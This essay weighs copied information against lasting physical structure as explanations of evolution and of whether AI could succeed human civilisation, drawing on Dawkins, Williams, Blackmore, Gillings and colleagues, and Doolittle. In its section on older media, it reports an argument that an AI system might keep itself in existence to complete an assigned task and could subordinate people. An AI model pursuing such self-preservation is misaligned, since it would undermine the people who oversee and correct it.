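# Copied information or lasting structure: which better explains the future of AI and human civilisation

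## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary theory explains why some things become common while others disappear, but theorists disagree about what those things are. Some say they are patterns of information, such as the sequence of a gene, which are copied from one physical thing to the next. Others say they are physical structures, such as bodies, colonies or ecosystems, which vary in how long they last, and that copying is only one way of lasting. The disagreement began in biology, but it also affects what we should expect of the future. Machines now copy information much faster than living things do, so they look like the natural successors to human civilisation if copying matters most. If lasting matters more, the future depends more on which bodies, machines and institutions can keep themselves in working order.

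The first view, here called the information frame, is that evolution is competition between copied patterns, whatever material holds them. The second, the structure frame, is that evolution is the differential survival of physical structures, whether or not anything copies them. A third position is an attempt to join the two by treating copied information as one kind of lasting structure.

Alvis Brazma, a bioinformatician, argues on Oxford University Press's OUPblog that until humans had language, nearly all the information on Earth that could outlast a generation was stored in DNA and similar molecules. Language let it spread to clay tablets, paper and memory chips. But people still depend on DNA, and if it failed, libraries and computers would soon fail too. Brazma's practical question is whether that dependence could end. In his book *Living Computers*, from the same publisher, he asks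 whether any future civilisation could do without proteins, DNA and RNA altogether.

Relevant writing is spread across biology, philosophy and the literature on AI, and the two sides rarely respond to each other directly. Biologists and philosophers who dispute whether selection needs copying mostly discuss genes, microbes and the chemistry that preceded life. Those who write about AI tend to adopt one frame in passing. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark defines life as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". This definition includes both frames, since retaining complexity is a kind of lasting and replicating is a kind of copying. A few lines later he rephrases it as a self-replicating information-processing system, which leaves out retaining complexity.

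### Natural selection, and why inheritance is not copying

Both frames lean on natural selection. The summary of it that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
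- Differences in success: individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

As long as these conditions hold, the population evolves. Lewontin stressed how little they require. They don't specify how inheritance works, so it could be through genes, other parts of the cell or culture. Nor do individuals have to compete for scarce resources. His example is two strains of bacteria dividing at different rates in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty, starting from equal numbers, the faster strain outnumbers the slower by about a thousand to one after ten hours.

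In 1970, Lewontin wrote of rates of survival and reproduction. In a 1985 version, which Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he wrote only of leaving different numbers of offspring. The change hardly matters for a rabbit, but it matters a good deal for something that lasts a long time and has no offspring, although even the 1970 version excludes such a thing because its third condition requires parents. Godfrey-Smith also points out that the 1985 version works best as a conditional statement: if something meets the conditions, it will evolve. Whether a given molecule, firm or computer program meets them is a separate factual question.

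Inheritance is a weaker requirement than copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) describes a population with equal numbers of creatures of size 0.75 and size 1. The small ones have three offspring each, with an average size of 0.85, and the large ones have four, with an average size of 0.9. The gap of 0.25 between the parents therefore shrinks to 0.05 between the two groups of offspring. Dividing the second gap by the first gives a heritability of 0.2, where heritability is the slope of the line that predicts an offspring's size from its parent's. Size is copied poorly, yet the average still rises from 0.875 among the parents to about 0.879 among the offspring. If both types had left equal numbers of offspring, the average would have stayed at 0.875, so selection accounts for the whole rise.

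Exact copying would give a heritability of 1, environmental effects aside. But a heritability of 1 does not require exact copying, because offspring can be larger or smaller than their parent and still match its size on average. The claim that evolution needs inheritance therefore does not imply that it needs copies.

### Replicators, carriers and media

The term "replicator" comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" and argued that natural selection cannot work without replicators. This definition includes any page that someone has photocopied. A more useful category is what Dawkins called an "active" replicator, a copied thing whose own features affect how many more copies there will be.

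An information carrier is the physical thing that holds a pattern, such as a particular DNA molecule or memory chip. The pattern can pass to another carrier, and it can also help make or direct something else, as a gene helps make a protein. The medium is the material the carrier is made of, such as nucleic acid, paper or silicon. Two carriers may share a medium, and a pattern may pass through several media.

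Persistence means continuing to exist, whether by durability, repair or copying. The biologists Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from heredity in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*. A system can carry over from one state to the next without any descent from parent to offspring. A few theorists go further than Thomas, Hamant and colleagues and count differences in survival as natural selection even where nothing has offspring.

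The information frame also depends on distinguishing a pattern from its copies. The evolutionary biologist George Williams insisted on this more firmly than Dawkins did. "The gene is a package of information, not an object," wrote Williams (1996), in *A Package of Information*. *Don Quixote* is the same book on paper, on a disc or read aloud. Philosophers call the pattern the type and each copy a token. No single gene token lasts long, since a gene loses half its material at every replication. The type can last as long as at least one carrier holds it, and it may outlive all of its early carriers by millions of years. In a passage that Nautilus's *Is DNA the Language of the Book of Life?* quotes, Williams grants that a message always needs some medium, and denies only that the medium is the message.

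However, whether two things are copies of one pattern depends on how closely one looks. A typographer can see differences between two printings of *Don Quixote* that a reader would consider the same book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem because a coarse description can make parent and offspring count as copies where a finer one shows that they differ. Without a principled way to choose between descriptions, the claim that copying is fundamental to evolution becomes arbitrary. The problem is worse for culture than for DNA, whose four-letter sequence at least suggests a natural level for comparison.

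### Three things called "structure"

In the broadest sense, a structure is an arrangement of matter that stays recognisably the same for some time. This definition covers at least three different things.

A lasting structure may be a particular object. In the chapter *The replicators* of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) gives the Matterhorn as an example of a unique collection of atoms that lasts long enough to deserve a name. Such an object lasts because little happens to it.

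A lasting structure may also be an organisation whose matter keeps changing. In *The metaphysics of evolution*, the philosopher Dupré (2017) gives the example of Jupiter's Red Spot, a storm that astronomers have watched for several centuries. Fast winds sustain it, and it would soon vanish if they stopped. Dupré argues that organisms are far more like the storm than like a mountain. They constantly take in matter and energy, and an organism in which nothing happens is dead. We therefore need to explain why a mountain changes, but how an organism stays the same. He adds that this contrast depends on the timescale, because a mountain is also a passing stage over the ages in which continents move.

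"Structure" can also mean a recurring kind of thing. Dawkins's example is raindrops, which are individually short-lived but form so often that we name the kind. They need no plan, because water and air always produce them under the right conditions. Williams's coffee cups also recur, but because people keep passing on the knowledge of how to make them. Someone who favours copied information as the explanation can therefore cite the cups as evidence, but not the raindrops.

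Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of persistence a writer means. Williams says that hands, feet and noses do not persist, and that only the information for making them does. Dupré says that an organism's persistence is something it achieves. Both could be right, because Williams is talking about a kind of body part that recurs over many generations and Dupré about one body during its own life. A real dispute starts only when someone asks which of the two facts better explains what the world will contain later.

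### Four cases in both frames

A granite mountain, a line of bacteria, a much-copied data file and a city differ in what lasts and what has copies, and they rate differently when judged by copied information than when judged by lasting structure.

| Case | What lasts | What has copies | Success in the information frame | Success in the structure frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite mountain | One object, through inertia | Nothing | None: without copies there is no contest | Standing after softer hills have worn away |
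| Bacterial lineage | An unbroken line of living cells | The DNA sequence | More copies of its genes than rival strains have | Cells that go on feeding, repairing themselves and dividing |
| Data file | A pattern of bits | The whole pattern | Many accurate copies, in any medium | Drives, power and people that keep the file readable |
| City | An organisation whose people and buildings change | Laws, skills and designs, but never the whole city | The spread of those parts, even after the city falls | Continued supply, repair and government |

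The mountain is a harder case for the structure frame than it looks, because selection means that some things do better than others, and a single mountain has nothing to be compared with. Thomas and colleagues restrict their persistence-based account to cases where several comparable arrangements exist together, and they exclude unique entities. A fairer example is a range of hills, some granite and some shale. As the shale wears down, granite makes up a growing share of what remains. But nothing new appears, and the total only falls unless geology raises more hills. A defender of the information frame will say that this is sorting and can hardly be called evolution.

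Both frames apply readily to bacteria. Tegmark says that when a cell divides, new atoms take up the old pattern, and in the information frame each division counts as a copy. But a daughter cell also receives half of its parent's body, including the membrane and the machinery that reads the DNA. This material is packaging in the information frame, but part of what lasts in the structure frame. Dupré adds that the cell must work to keep its sequence accurate, so the sequence is as much a result of the cell's stability as a source of it. But he also argues that only sexual species hold together well enough to count as individuals, which would make each bacterium a structure in the second sense and the lineage something looser.

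The computer file is the best example for the information frame. Williams thought that using a computer may have shaped his views, because moving the same information between media and back again made it obvious that the information was separable from any of them. Yet a file does nothing to copy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that people who use a photocopier care about the page and ignore the machine, "even if it does all the work". Godfrey-Smith uses the term "scaffolded reproducers" for things that depend on something else to reproduce them, such as viruses and chromosomes, and the file is plainly one of these. It may not even be a replicator in the stricter sense, which requires that a thing's content affect whether it is copied. A popular song spreads because of what is in it, whereas a backup program copies a log file on schedule whatever the log contains.

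The two frames differ most when applied to cities. If a city's alphabet and legal code spread to a hundred other towns before an invader burned it down, it succeeded in the information frame but failed in the structure frame. The reverse is true of a city that has fed, governed and rebuilt itself for three thousand years without anyone elsewhere imitating it. People have long compared societies to living bodies, and *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) traces the comparison from Plato and Hobbes to twentieth-century sociology. It partly supports the structure frame, because a city, like a body, outlives its parts. But bodies have offspring that resemble them, and cities seldom do. The information frame also has a problem here, because it requires culture to come in units that people copy fairly exactly, and laws and skills change a good deal as people pass them on.

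### What each frame predicts

In the information frame, patterns should move into whatever media copy them fastest and most accurately, so machine media may displace brains and DNA or absorb the information they hold. Tegmark calls the result Life 3.0, life that designs its own hardware as well as its own software. In the structure frame, the outcome depends on upkeep. People build and maintain the hardware on which AI runs. To exist without them, according to Brazma, AI would need robots to repair the machines, recycle their materials and mine for more. Under the structure frame, until machines can do all of that, AI will last only as long as the people and institutions that maintain it.

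## The case that evolution is about copied information

Few animals live longer than a couple of centuries, yet some of their genes are hundreds of millions of years old. Richard Dawkins built *The Selfish Gene* on this contrast. A gene can outlast the body it is in because other bodies hold copies of it, whereas the body itself is not copied. Which genes remain after a long time depends on their fecundity, fidelity and longevity, the three qualities listed in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

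### Why genes outlast bodies

Fecundity is how many copies a replicator produces, fidelity is how accurate they are, and longevity is how long each one lasts. Suppose that in each period a fraction *d* of the existing copies breaks up, each copy produces *f* new ones, and a fraction *q* of the new ones is accurate. The number of accurate copies then changes by a factor of 1 − *d* + *fq* per period, so a gain in one of the three properties can offset a loss in another.

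Suppose a durable molecule loses 1% of its copies per period and gains two accurate ones for every hundred. Its numbers rise by about 10% over ten periods. A fragile molecule loses 90% of its copies per period but makes three new ones from each, a tenth of them faulty. Its accurate copies multiply by 2.8 per period, and nearly 30,000-fold over ten. So where raw materials are plentiful, fast copying easily beats durability. Accuracy still matters, because if fewer than three in ten of the fragile molecule's new copies were accurate, the number of accurate copies would shrink.

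Bodies are not replicators because they do not pass on the changes they undergo. A lizard that loses its tail has young with tails, whereas a mutation in its eggs can reach all its descendants. In sexual species even a whole genome lasts only one generation, because each offspring gets half of each parent's genes in a new combination. A stretch of DNA can stay intact for many generations if it is short enough that this reshuffling rarely breaks it.

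Much of Dawkins's account extends the work of George Williams, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. *The evolutionary gene* (2015) quotes Williams's 1966 definition of a gene, which doesn't mention DNA and covers any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours several times faster than the information changes by itself. A variant that raises its carriers' success by 1% and mutates once in 100,000 copyings qualifies because selection is a thousand times stronger than mutation, but a sexual animal's whole genome does not qualify.

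Williams later complained that Dawkins had not gone far enough, because he had defined the replicator as a physical object that duplicates itself. Williams blamed this on everyone identifying genes with DNA. He wanted biologists to keep matter and information apart. Matter has mass, charge and length, while information has bytes and redundancy, and descriptions of one can't be translated into the other. When two insect colonies compete, for instance, the insects that fight or starve are material, but the lasting result is a change in which genes are common. According to Nautilus, however, some philosophers think it was a mistake to treat DNA as carrying something called information that other molecules lack.

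The best evidence for the gene's-eye view is behaviour that destroys the body performing it. A worker honeybee that stings a person usually dies. Williams pointed to kinship. Bee sisters with the same father receive identical genes from him and share on average half of what their mother gives them, so they have three-quarters of their genes in common. In *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, the computer scientist Adleman (2024) makes the same argument using copy number, the number of physical things that hold a pattern at a given moment. The worker's death subtracts one from the copy number of each of her genes, but it may save the queen, who produces nearly all the new copies. A defender of lasting structure can rightly reply that the surviving colony is itself a structure, but the genetic account also links the amount of sacrifice to the degree of kinship, which biologists can measure.

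Adleman extends the explanation to soldiers who die for people they are hardly related to. He suggests that they are protecting other people who hold the same beliefs and can go on teaching them. This is much harder to test, because there is no figure for shared belief comparable to the three-quarters of their genes that sister bees share.

### From genes to any copied information

If a gene is information, then evolution isn't limited to DNA. Adleman uses the word "prene" for any unit of information that a physical thing, such as a molecule, a brain or a computer, can store. A prene goes extinct when no copies of it remain.

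Adleman's most striking example is smallpox. The last person to catch the deadlier form of the virus naturally was a three-year-old girl in Bangladesh in 1975, and the only known samples are in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. But since the early 1990s computers have stored the virus's genome as a text of about 185,000 letters, which anyone can find online. Adleman's laboratory had a machine that turned short typed sequences into DNA. He concludes that computers have become a second host for the virus, and that destroying the last samples would not make it extinct.

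The example shows that a pattern can outlast all its biological carriers and still be able to return. But its return depends on things outside the file. Someone would have to want the virus, buy the chemicals, assemble the full genome and supply living cells for it to infect. Adleman treats all of these as the file's opportunity, but they also require working structures.

Dawkins has long held that the logic of natural selection applies throughout the universe, a view known as universal Darwinism. In Edge's *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, he describes natural selection as "the differential survival of coded information" that can influence its own chances of replication, and he conjectures that any life elsewhere will be Darwinian too. The psychologist Susan Blackmore does not require the information to influence its own replication. In *Memes and Tremes* (2018), she holds that evolution inevitably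 begins whenever information of any kind is copied, varied and selected.

Max Tegmark, whose definition of life also treats information as the thing copied, uses storage figures in Scientific American to argue that the main activity has already moved from genes to culture. He estimates that a person's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, hold about 100 terabytes, while the DNA that person was born with holds about one gigabyte. Human DNA has changed little in 50,000 years, but the information in brains, books and computers has grown enormously in that time. These figures are good evidence that culture now changes faster than genes do, but not that it could do without them. Tegmark himself says that biological hardware still limits every form of life we know.

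Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, draws the boldest conclusion, which is that people are, in her view, stepping stones in the evolution of copied information. She starts from the observation that matter and energy cannot increase but information apparently can. Copying creates more information, she says, but new information appears only when the copies vary and some don't survive long enough to be copied again. On her account, this process has started three times on Earth. It began with genes. It started again when one species of ape became good at imitation, which gave rise to memes, the skills, stories and habits that people copy from one another. Now machines are beginning to store, copy, vary and select digital information, which she called "temes" and later "tremes". Each replicator made the next possible, since genes built brains that could imitate, and the resulting culture built computers.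 She suggests that we may end up supplying energy to a larger system, as mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, do for complex cells.

Blackmore's readers asked what was special about the third replicator, since a song on a computer seems to be the same song that people hum. In her reply on the website of the National Humanities Center (2010), she wrote that her own intuition suggested something new "but logic found no reason why". She eventually decided that digital information becomes a distinct replicator when machines copy, vary and select it without human help. In 2010 she thought that people still did most of the varying and selecting. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, an account of her later thinking, treats this test as met, citing software at Amazon and Google that varies and selects advertisements. That seems premature. Although nobody at either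 company looks at each advertisement, the companies set the software's goals, pay for the servers and can switch them off.

A more modest version of her claim, that the copying machinery is new but the kind of information is not, is easier to defend. If Williams is right that a message stays the same in any medium, a new medium does not create a new kind of information. Adleman accepts this and allows that one pattern can be stored in a molecule, a brain and a computer at the same time. A forecast that machines will displace people requires only the new copying machinery.

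Culture is the weaker part of Blackmore's sequence. She acknowledges that Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, leading theorists of cultural evolution, deny that cultural variants are replicators. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines*, a blog post by a former meme enthusiast, objects more generally that evolution does not require discrete replicators. The earlier example of creatures whose average size rose, although no parent copied its size exactly, supports this objection. If so, the line from genes to computers passes through culture, which evolves without much exact copying and resembles genes less than computer files do.

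### From RNA to digital code

The biologists Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp and the communication scholar Martin Hilbert make the fullest argument from this history to the future in *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016). They begin with what biologists call major transitions, which are changes in how living things store or pass on hereditary information, or in what counts as an individual, that open a new level of organisation. Their main sequence of media runs from RNA, before about 3.8 billion years ago, to DNA, then to human culture over the last 100,000 years, and now to digital code. Each later medium depended on those that already existed.

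They also stress how fast the latest step has been. After DNA took over, complex cells took a billion years to appear, and animals with nervous systems took about two billion more. Language came 500 million years later, writing 100,000 years after language, and the printing press 4,500 years after writing. In the mid-1980s, less than 1% of the information that people stored by technical means was digital, and about thirty years later the share was over 99%. That last change was remarkably fast, but the claim that the steps are accelerating is less secure. The second interval is longer than the first, and people know far more about the recent past, so a list detailed enough to include the printing press will have more entries close to the present.

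Gillings and colleagues then compare digital information with living things in five respects:

- Storage: the amount of stored digital information doubled about every 2.5 years for three decades and reached roughly 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014. One byte can encode four DNA letters, so the genomes of all 7.2 billion people then alive would have filled about 10¹⁹ bytes, some 500 times less.
- Replication: both genes and language became more accurate over time, the first with DNA and the second with alphabets and printing. Digital copying continues the trend, because engineers can make its error rate as low as they like within the capacity of the channel.
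- Expression: a genome acts on the world through the body it helps to build. Digital code acts through software that sets prices, allocates work, chooses what people see online and controls medical devices such as pacemakers.
- Selection: some files multiply while others stay as a single copy. The process is more Lamarckian than Darwinian, meaning that useful changes are mostly deliberate and pass straight into the next copy, as when someone edits a Wikipedia page.
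- Variation: copying errors are very rare, but recombination has almost no limits. Animals and plants mostly mix genes with their own kind, whereas a program could in principle combine any data stored anywhere.

The comparison is strongest for replication and weakest for selection, because people do the selecting in most of the examples. A video spreads because viewers like it, and Gillings and colleagues' best example of automated competition, computer viruses against antivirus software, still involves programmers on both sides. They grant that digital systems cannot replicate without energy and instructions, but answer that an animal deprived of food cannot either. However, an animal finds its own food, while a data centre relies on a supplier for its electricity. Whether machines could ever obtain their own energy is a separate question about hardware.

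### When digital storage would overtake DNA

In the most quoted part of the paper, Gillings and colleagues forecast that digital storage, growing by 30 to 38% a year, will in about 110 years match the information in the DNA of all the cells on Earth. That DNA amounts to an estimated 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, or 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes at four pairs to the byte.

The DNA total is 2.65 × 10¹⁵ times the 2014 storage figure. At an annual growth rate *g*, storage would take ln(2.65 × 10¹⁵) / ln(1 + *g*) years to reach that total, or about 35.5 / ln(1 + *g*). Growth of 38% gives the published figure of 110 years, but growth of 30% gives 135, so the published figure uses the top of the range.

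| Yearly growth in storage | Years from 2014 | Date of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 110 | 2124 |
| 32% (doubling every 2.5 years) | 128 | 2142 |
| 30% | 135 | 2149 |
| 20% | 195 | 2209 |
| 10% | 373 | 2387 |

The starting estimate of stored data has little effect on the projected date. In an article for The Conversation, the same researchers put the storage capacity of the internet at nearly 10²⁴ bytes, about 200 times the figure in their paper. At 38% annual growth, that brings the date forward by only 16 years. The growth rate matters much more. They took it from a 2011 study that Hilbert co-wrote, and even their 2014 total was an extrapolation. To match their projection, the world would need to be storing between about 116 × 10²¹ and 240 × 10²¹ bytes in 2026. If growth has been nearer to 20% a year and stays there, the crossing moves into the next century.

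The forecast assumes both continued growth in demand and storage far denser than today's memory cards. A one-terabyte card weighs roughly a quarter of a gram, so storing 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes would take more than 3 × 10²¹ kilograms of cards, over twice the mass of the oceans.

But the more serious problem is that the DNA figure counts copies. An oak tree has nearly the same genome in each of its living cells, and the total counts it once for every cell. When Gillings and colleagues compared digital storage with human DNA, they counted one genome per person and found that digital storage was larger by 500 to 1. For the whole biosphere they counted one genome per cell, and DNA was larger by more than 10¹⁵ to 1. Much of that reversal comes from the change of method. In Blackmore's terms, the extra copies are more information but hardly any new information.

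Suppose we count distinct genomes instead. The paper puts the largest known animal and plant genomes at about 30 gigabytes. Digital storage in 2014 could have held more than 160 billion genomes of that size, far more than any plausible number of animal and plant species. Microbes may have many more species, but their genomes are thousands of times smaller. One could count every individual's genome, since individuals differ, but for bacteria this again means one genome per cell, and most of those are nearly identical. So on any count of distinct genetic information, digital storage had probably moved ahead before the forecast was published. Digital storage is also full of duplicates, though, and a fair comparison would have to remove those too.

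A count of bytes also doesn't measure what the bytes can do. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, illustrates this with two strings of fourteen letters, "hellohowareyou" and "oooyhaerlelhwu". They contain the same letters, so they score the same on a standard measure of capacity to carry information, but only the first means anything to an English reader. Similarly, a disk of random numbers may be as full as a disk of working software.

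Nothing in Adleman's theory implies that anything happens when the total amount of digital data passes the total amount of DNA. Adleman does regard copy number as the most important fact about a prene, so a defender of the information frame could accept that the totals count copies and say that copies are what matter. But copy number belongs to a particular pattern that competes with other patterns, and "all DNA" and "all digital data" don't compete in that way. If distinct information were what counted, digital data has already passed DNA, and people still run the power stations.

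The argument does not need the forecast, because its stronger premises do not depend on totals. Digital copying is fast, cheap and very accurate, nearly all recorded culture now has a digital form, and software increasingly acts on the world directly. These facts make it reasonable to expect that much of what people now pass on through brains and paper will pass through machines, but they do not show what will happen to the people.

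### What became of the older media

Gillings and colleagues claim in The Conversation that each past transition "essentially resulted in the enslavement of the old information carriers". RNA became a messenger for DNA, free-living bacteria became energy producers inside larger cells, and most cells in a many-celled body now exist to support the few that reproduce. This implies that people could be the next information carriers to be subordinated.

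These cases differ in an important respect. Only one of them clearly replaced the medium that held an organism's hereditary information.

| Transition | Hereditary medium | What became of the older carriers |
|---|---|---|
| RNA to DNA | Changed from RNA to DNA in cells | RNA took on other work in every cell, and remains the genome of many viruses |
| Complex cells | DNA before and after | Some bacteria became mitochondria and chloroplasts |
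| Many-celled bodies | DNA before and after | Most cells stopped passing genes to the next generation |
| Human culture | DNA, with brains and later writing added | DNA still builds every brain |

Even the replacement of RNA was incomplete. RNA is more than a "messenger" today, since it also forms the core of the machinery that makes proteins, and no cell can live without it. It still carries the genomes of some viruses, which are the source of the paper's own figures for the size of RNA genomes. Scientists also infer the early RNA stage from indirect evidence, and Blackmore says only that RNA-like replicators "possibly" preceded DNA. The historical case for one medium driving out another therefore rests on a single, partial and very ancient example. The record better supports the generalisation that new carriers of information tend to use old ones and go on depending on them.

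Whether the bacteria that became mitochondria were defeated depends on how we measure success. A human cell may contain hundreds of mitochondria, each with its own DNA, so by number of copies these bacteria did extremely well, but they lost the ability to live alone. Someone alarmed that humans might end up like mitochondria cares about independence, which does not count as success when we measure it by copied information.

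Gillings and colleagues see two broad outcomes. In the first, biological and digital information compete, and people may die out or serve as hosts to something that exploits them. They argue that an AI system would not have to be conscious for this to happen, because keeping itself in existence could be a good way to complete an assigned task. In the second, biological and digital information fuse into a higher-level organism with a division of labour. They think this fusion has begun, and mention cochlear implants, automated share trading and the third of American marriages that start online.

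These examples show how dependent people have become on computers, but dependence is not yet a transition of the kind in the table. A mitochondrion reproduces only inside its cell, and a liver cell can get copies of its genes into the next generation only by helping the body reproduce. People still have children without computers, and factories can build computers for owners who have no children. Until people and computers reproduce as a unit, they are better described as partners than as one organism. Whether humanity would survive such a fusion depends on what one thinks has to survive.

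Sherwin considers a third possibility, that humans and AI drift apart into different environments, much as one species can split into two. Machines and people do best in very different conditions, so he expects little hostility if both behave intelligently. At present, however, they share the same environment and resources. Gillings and colleagues report that data centres' share of the world's electricity use rose from 1% to almost 3% in a decade. Machines could separate from us only if they had their own sources of power and materials and could repair themselves without human help.

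## The case that evolution is about lasting structure

Richard Dawkins, the best-known advocate of the gene's-eye view, also gave the rival view its slogan. He wrote in *The Selfish Gene* that Darwin's survival of the fittest is "a special case of a more general law of survival of the stable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he made the remark in passing, and that he thought life began with selection among molecules for stability. Dawkins then turned to replicators, but defenders of the structure frame think the more general law still applies.

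### Selection without offspring

*From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) takes an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz. Weathering turns the feldspar to clay but does little to the quartz grains, which rivers and waves carry away, so most beaches are what remains of eroded granite. The surviving grains are on average more resistant than those in the original rock, although no grain has had offspring. Unlike a lone mountain, the grains also form a population. Van Valen admitted that evolution can't do much without reproduction, but he thought selection had still taken place.

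Biologists usually measure fitness by offspring, but the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard used cases like this to argue for measuring it by how long a lineage persists. Someone might prefer his measure because it doesn't depend on what counts as a new individual. In an aspen grove, for example, new trunks sprout from a shared root system. A botanist could call each trunk a new tree, which gives the grove thousands of offspring, or call the whole grove one growing plant, which gives it none. The grove's chance of surviving the next fire is the same under both descriptions.

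Bouchard's measure has trouble with simpler cases. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria both persist but one comes to outnumber the other, a difference that persistence alone seems to miss. A defender of Bouchard's view can answer that the more numerous strain is less likely to die out later. But forecasting how long each strain will last is harder than counting the bacteria now.

Other philosophers doubt that survival without reproduction should be called natural selection. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this use of the theory artificial. Samir Okasha calls such selection "weak", because he thinks it cannot produce adaptations. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, instead revises Lewontin's conditions so that they no longer require reproduction. Bourrat considers the disagreement over the name mostly a matter of terminology. He wants to know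 whether survival and reproduction are two different processes, or whether selection among things that merely survive can lead to selection among things that reproduce.

### A planet with no offspring

The most ambitious use of persistence concerns the whole Earth. The chemist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings together keep the planet fit for life. Many biologists rejected it because they thought natural selection needed a population that reproduces, and there is only one Earth. The biochemist Ford Doolittle was an early critic but later changed his mind. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, he proposes treating all life on Earth as a single individual and counting differential persistence as a result of natural selection. He develops the case at book length in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2024).

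His argument is easiest to follow if we imagine life starting on many planets. On some, it soon ruins the conditions it needs. On others, living things happen to have traits that help keep conditions stable. After a few billion years, most of the remaining biospheres will have such traits, and the oldest will probably have accumulated several, even though no biosphere has reproduced or competed with another.

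Doolittle's main example is the exchange of genes between unrelated microbes, which lets local populations adjust quickly to sudden change and helps keep nutrients circulating while species come and go. He thinks the exchange arose because ordinary selection favoured viruses and plasmids (small loops of DNA) that were good at moving between cells, not because it benefited the planet. But a biosphere whose microbes exchanged genes was then more likely to last.

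Selection by survival may explain Earth's long habitability, but nobody has a good way to confirm this, because we can examine only our own biosphere and have no dead ones to compare it with. Any observers would find that their own planet had stayed habitable, whether it had stabilising traits or was merely lucky. Doolittle concedes that his reasoning comes close to this kind of observer effect.

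*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) distinguishes selection by survival from sequential selection, which needs only one planet and no competition between planets. Suppose an arrangement of life and climate that undermines itself soon collapses, and the surviving organisms form a new one, until a stable arrangement turns up. If nine arrangements in ten last a million years and the tenth lasts a billion, the planet will spend about 99% of its history in a stable one. This process requires some life to survive every collapse.

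Doolittle and the philosopher Andrew Inkpen have also applied persistence to processes on a smaller scale than the planet, using the phrase "the song, not the singer". The song is a process such as the nitrogen cycle, and the singers are the microbes that carry out its steps. Species of microbe die out, but others take over their steps and the cycle continues. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, a modelling paper from 2025, describes this as recruitment. The cycle supplies compounds such as nitrate and ammonium, organisms evolve that live by converting one into another, and their activity keeps the cycle going. The cycle is therefore continually "re-produced", in the sense of being produced again, although it has no offspring. Doolittle and Inkpen's idea also implies that the cycle's persistence affects which genes become common, because some do so only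 in organisms that would be extinct or very different if the cycle had stopped.

This is hard to test, because we would have to compare the actual nitrogen cycle with a version that had no history of selection for persistence, and no such version exists. In describing a grant for work on the theory, the John Templeton Foundation identifies another difficulty, which is finding a non-arbitrary way to define what is persisting. If all the microbes in a cycle have changed and its rate has doubled, is it the same cycle? The information frame has a similar problem in deciding when two things are copies, so in both frames the units depend partly on how we define them.

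Some writers think that Gaia doesn't require natural selection among planets. Bourrat, in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia*, argues that selection at a lower level, for instance among ecosystems, could give the Earth adaptations. Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia*, go further and argue that the Earth can be an organism without being the kind of individual on which natural selection acts.

### A proposed law of increasing function

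Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, extend selection to stars and minerals. The mineralogist Robert Hazen is one of them. Stars begin as mostly hydrogen and helium, and their fusion and final explosions produce more than a hundred elements. About 20 minerals condensed in the gas around the first ageing stars, while Earth now has over 5,900 known kinds. In both cases, as in life, many parts can combine in an enormous number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last better than others. Wong and colleagues name three sources of selection:

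- Static persistence: matter tends to stay in an arrangement unless it has an easy route to a more stable one. Wood and oxygen would be more stable as carbon dioxide and water, but wood doesn't burst into flames, because burning needs a large input of energy to start.
- Dynamic persistence: stars, hurricanes and animals last in the way that Jupiter's Red Spot does, and selection favours whatever helps to keep such a process going. A fire, for example, heats the fuel around it.
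- Novelty generation: where many useful arrangements are still untried, selection favours systems that keep finding new ones. Feathers may have kept animals warm or served for display before they helped any animal to fly.

They measure the result by "functional information", an idea from the biologist Jack Szostak. If *M* of *N* possible arrangements perform some function at least as well as a chosen standard, the functional information is −log₂(*M*/*N*) bits. For example, a strand of RNA ten letters long has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them speed up a certain reaction at least tenfold, that level of performance has a functional information of 10 bits. If only 16 speed it up at least a hundredfold, that higher level has 16 bits. The proposed law is that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions.

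Stated this way, the law is close to true by definition. Selection for a function keeps the arrangements that perform it better, these are usually rarer, and functional information measures that rarity. Functional information would rise even on Van Valen's beach if we took resistance to weathering as the function, although the sea has made no new kind of grain. The more substantial claim is that stars, minerals and living things share these conditions, and that something keeps supplying new arrangements.

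Wong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate functional information for most systems of interest, because that would require knowing how well every possible arrangement works. They also acknowledge that change seems bounded in non-living systems but open-ended in life. They attribute this partly to living things having far more possible arrangements to explore, but they also think living things use information to find new sources of energy, which power further learning. Here they concede a good deal to the information frame, since stars and minerals don't use information this way.

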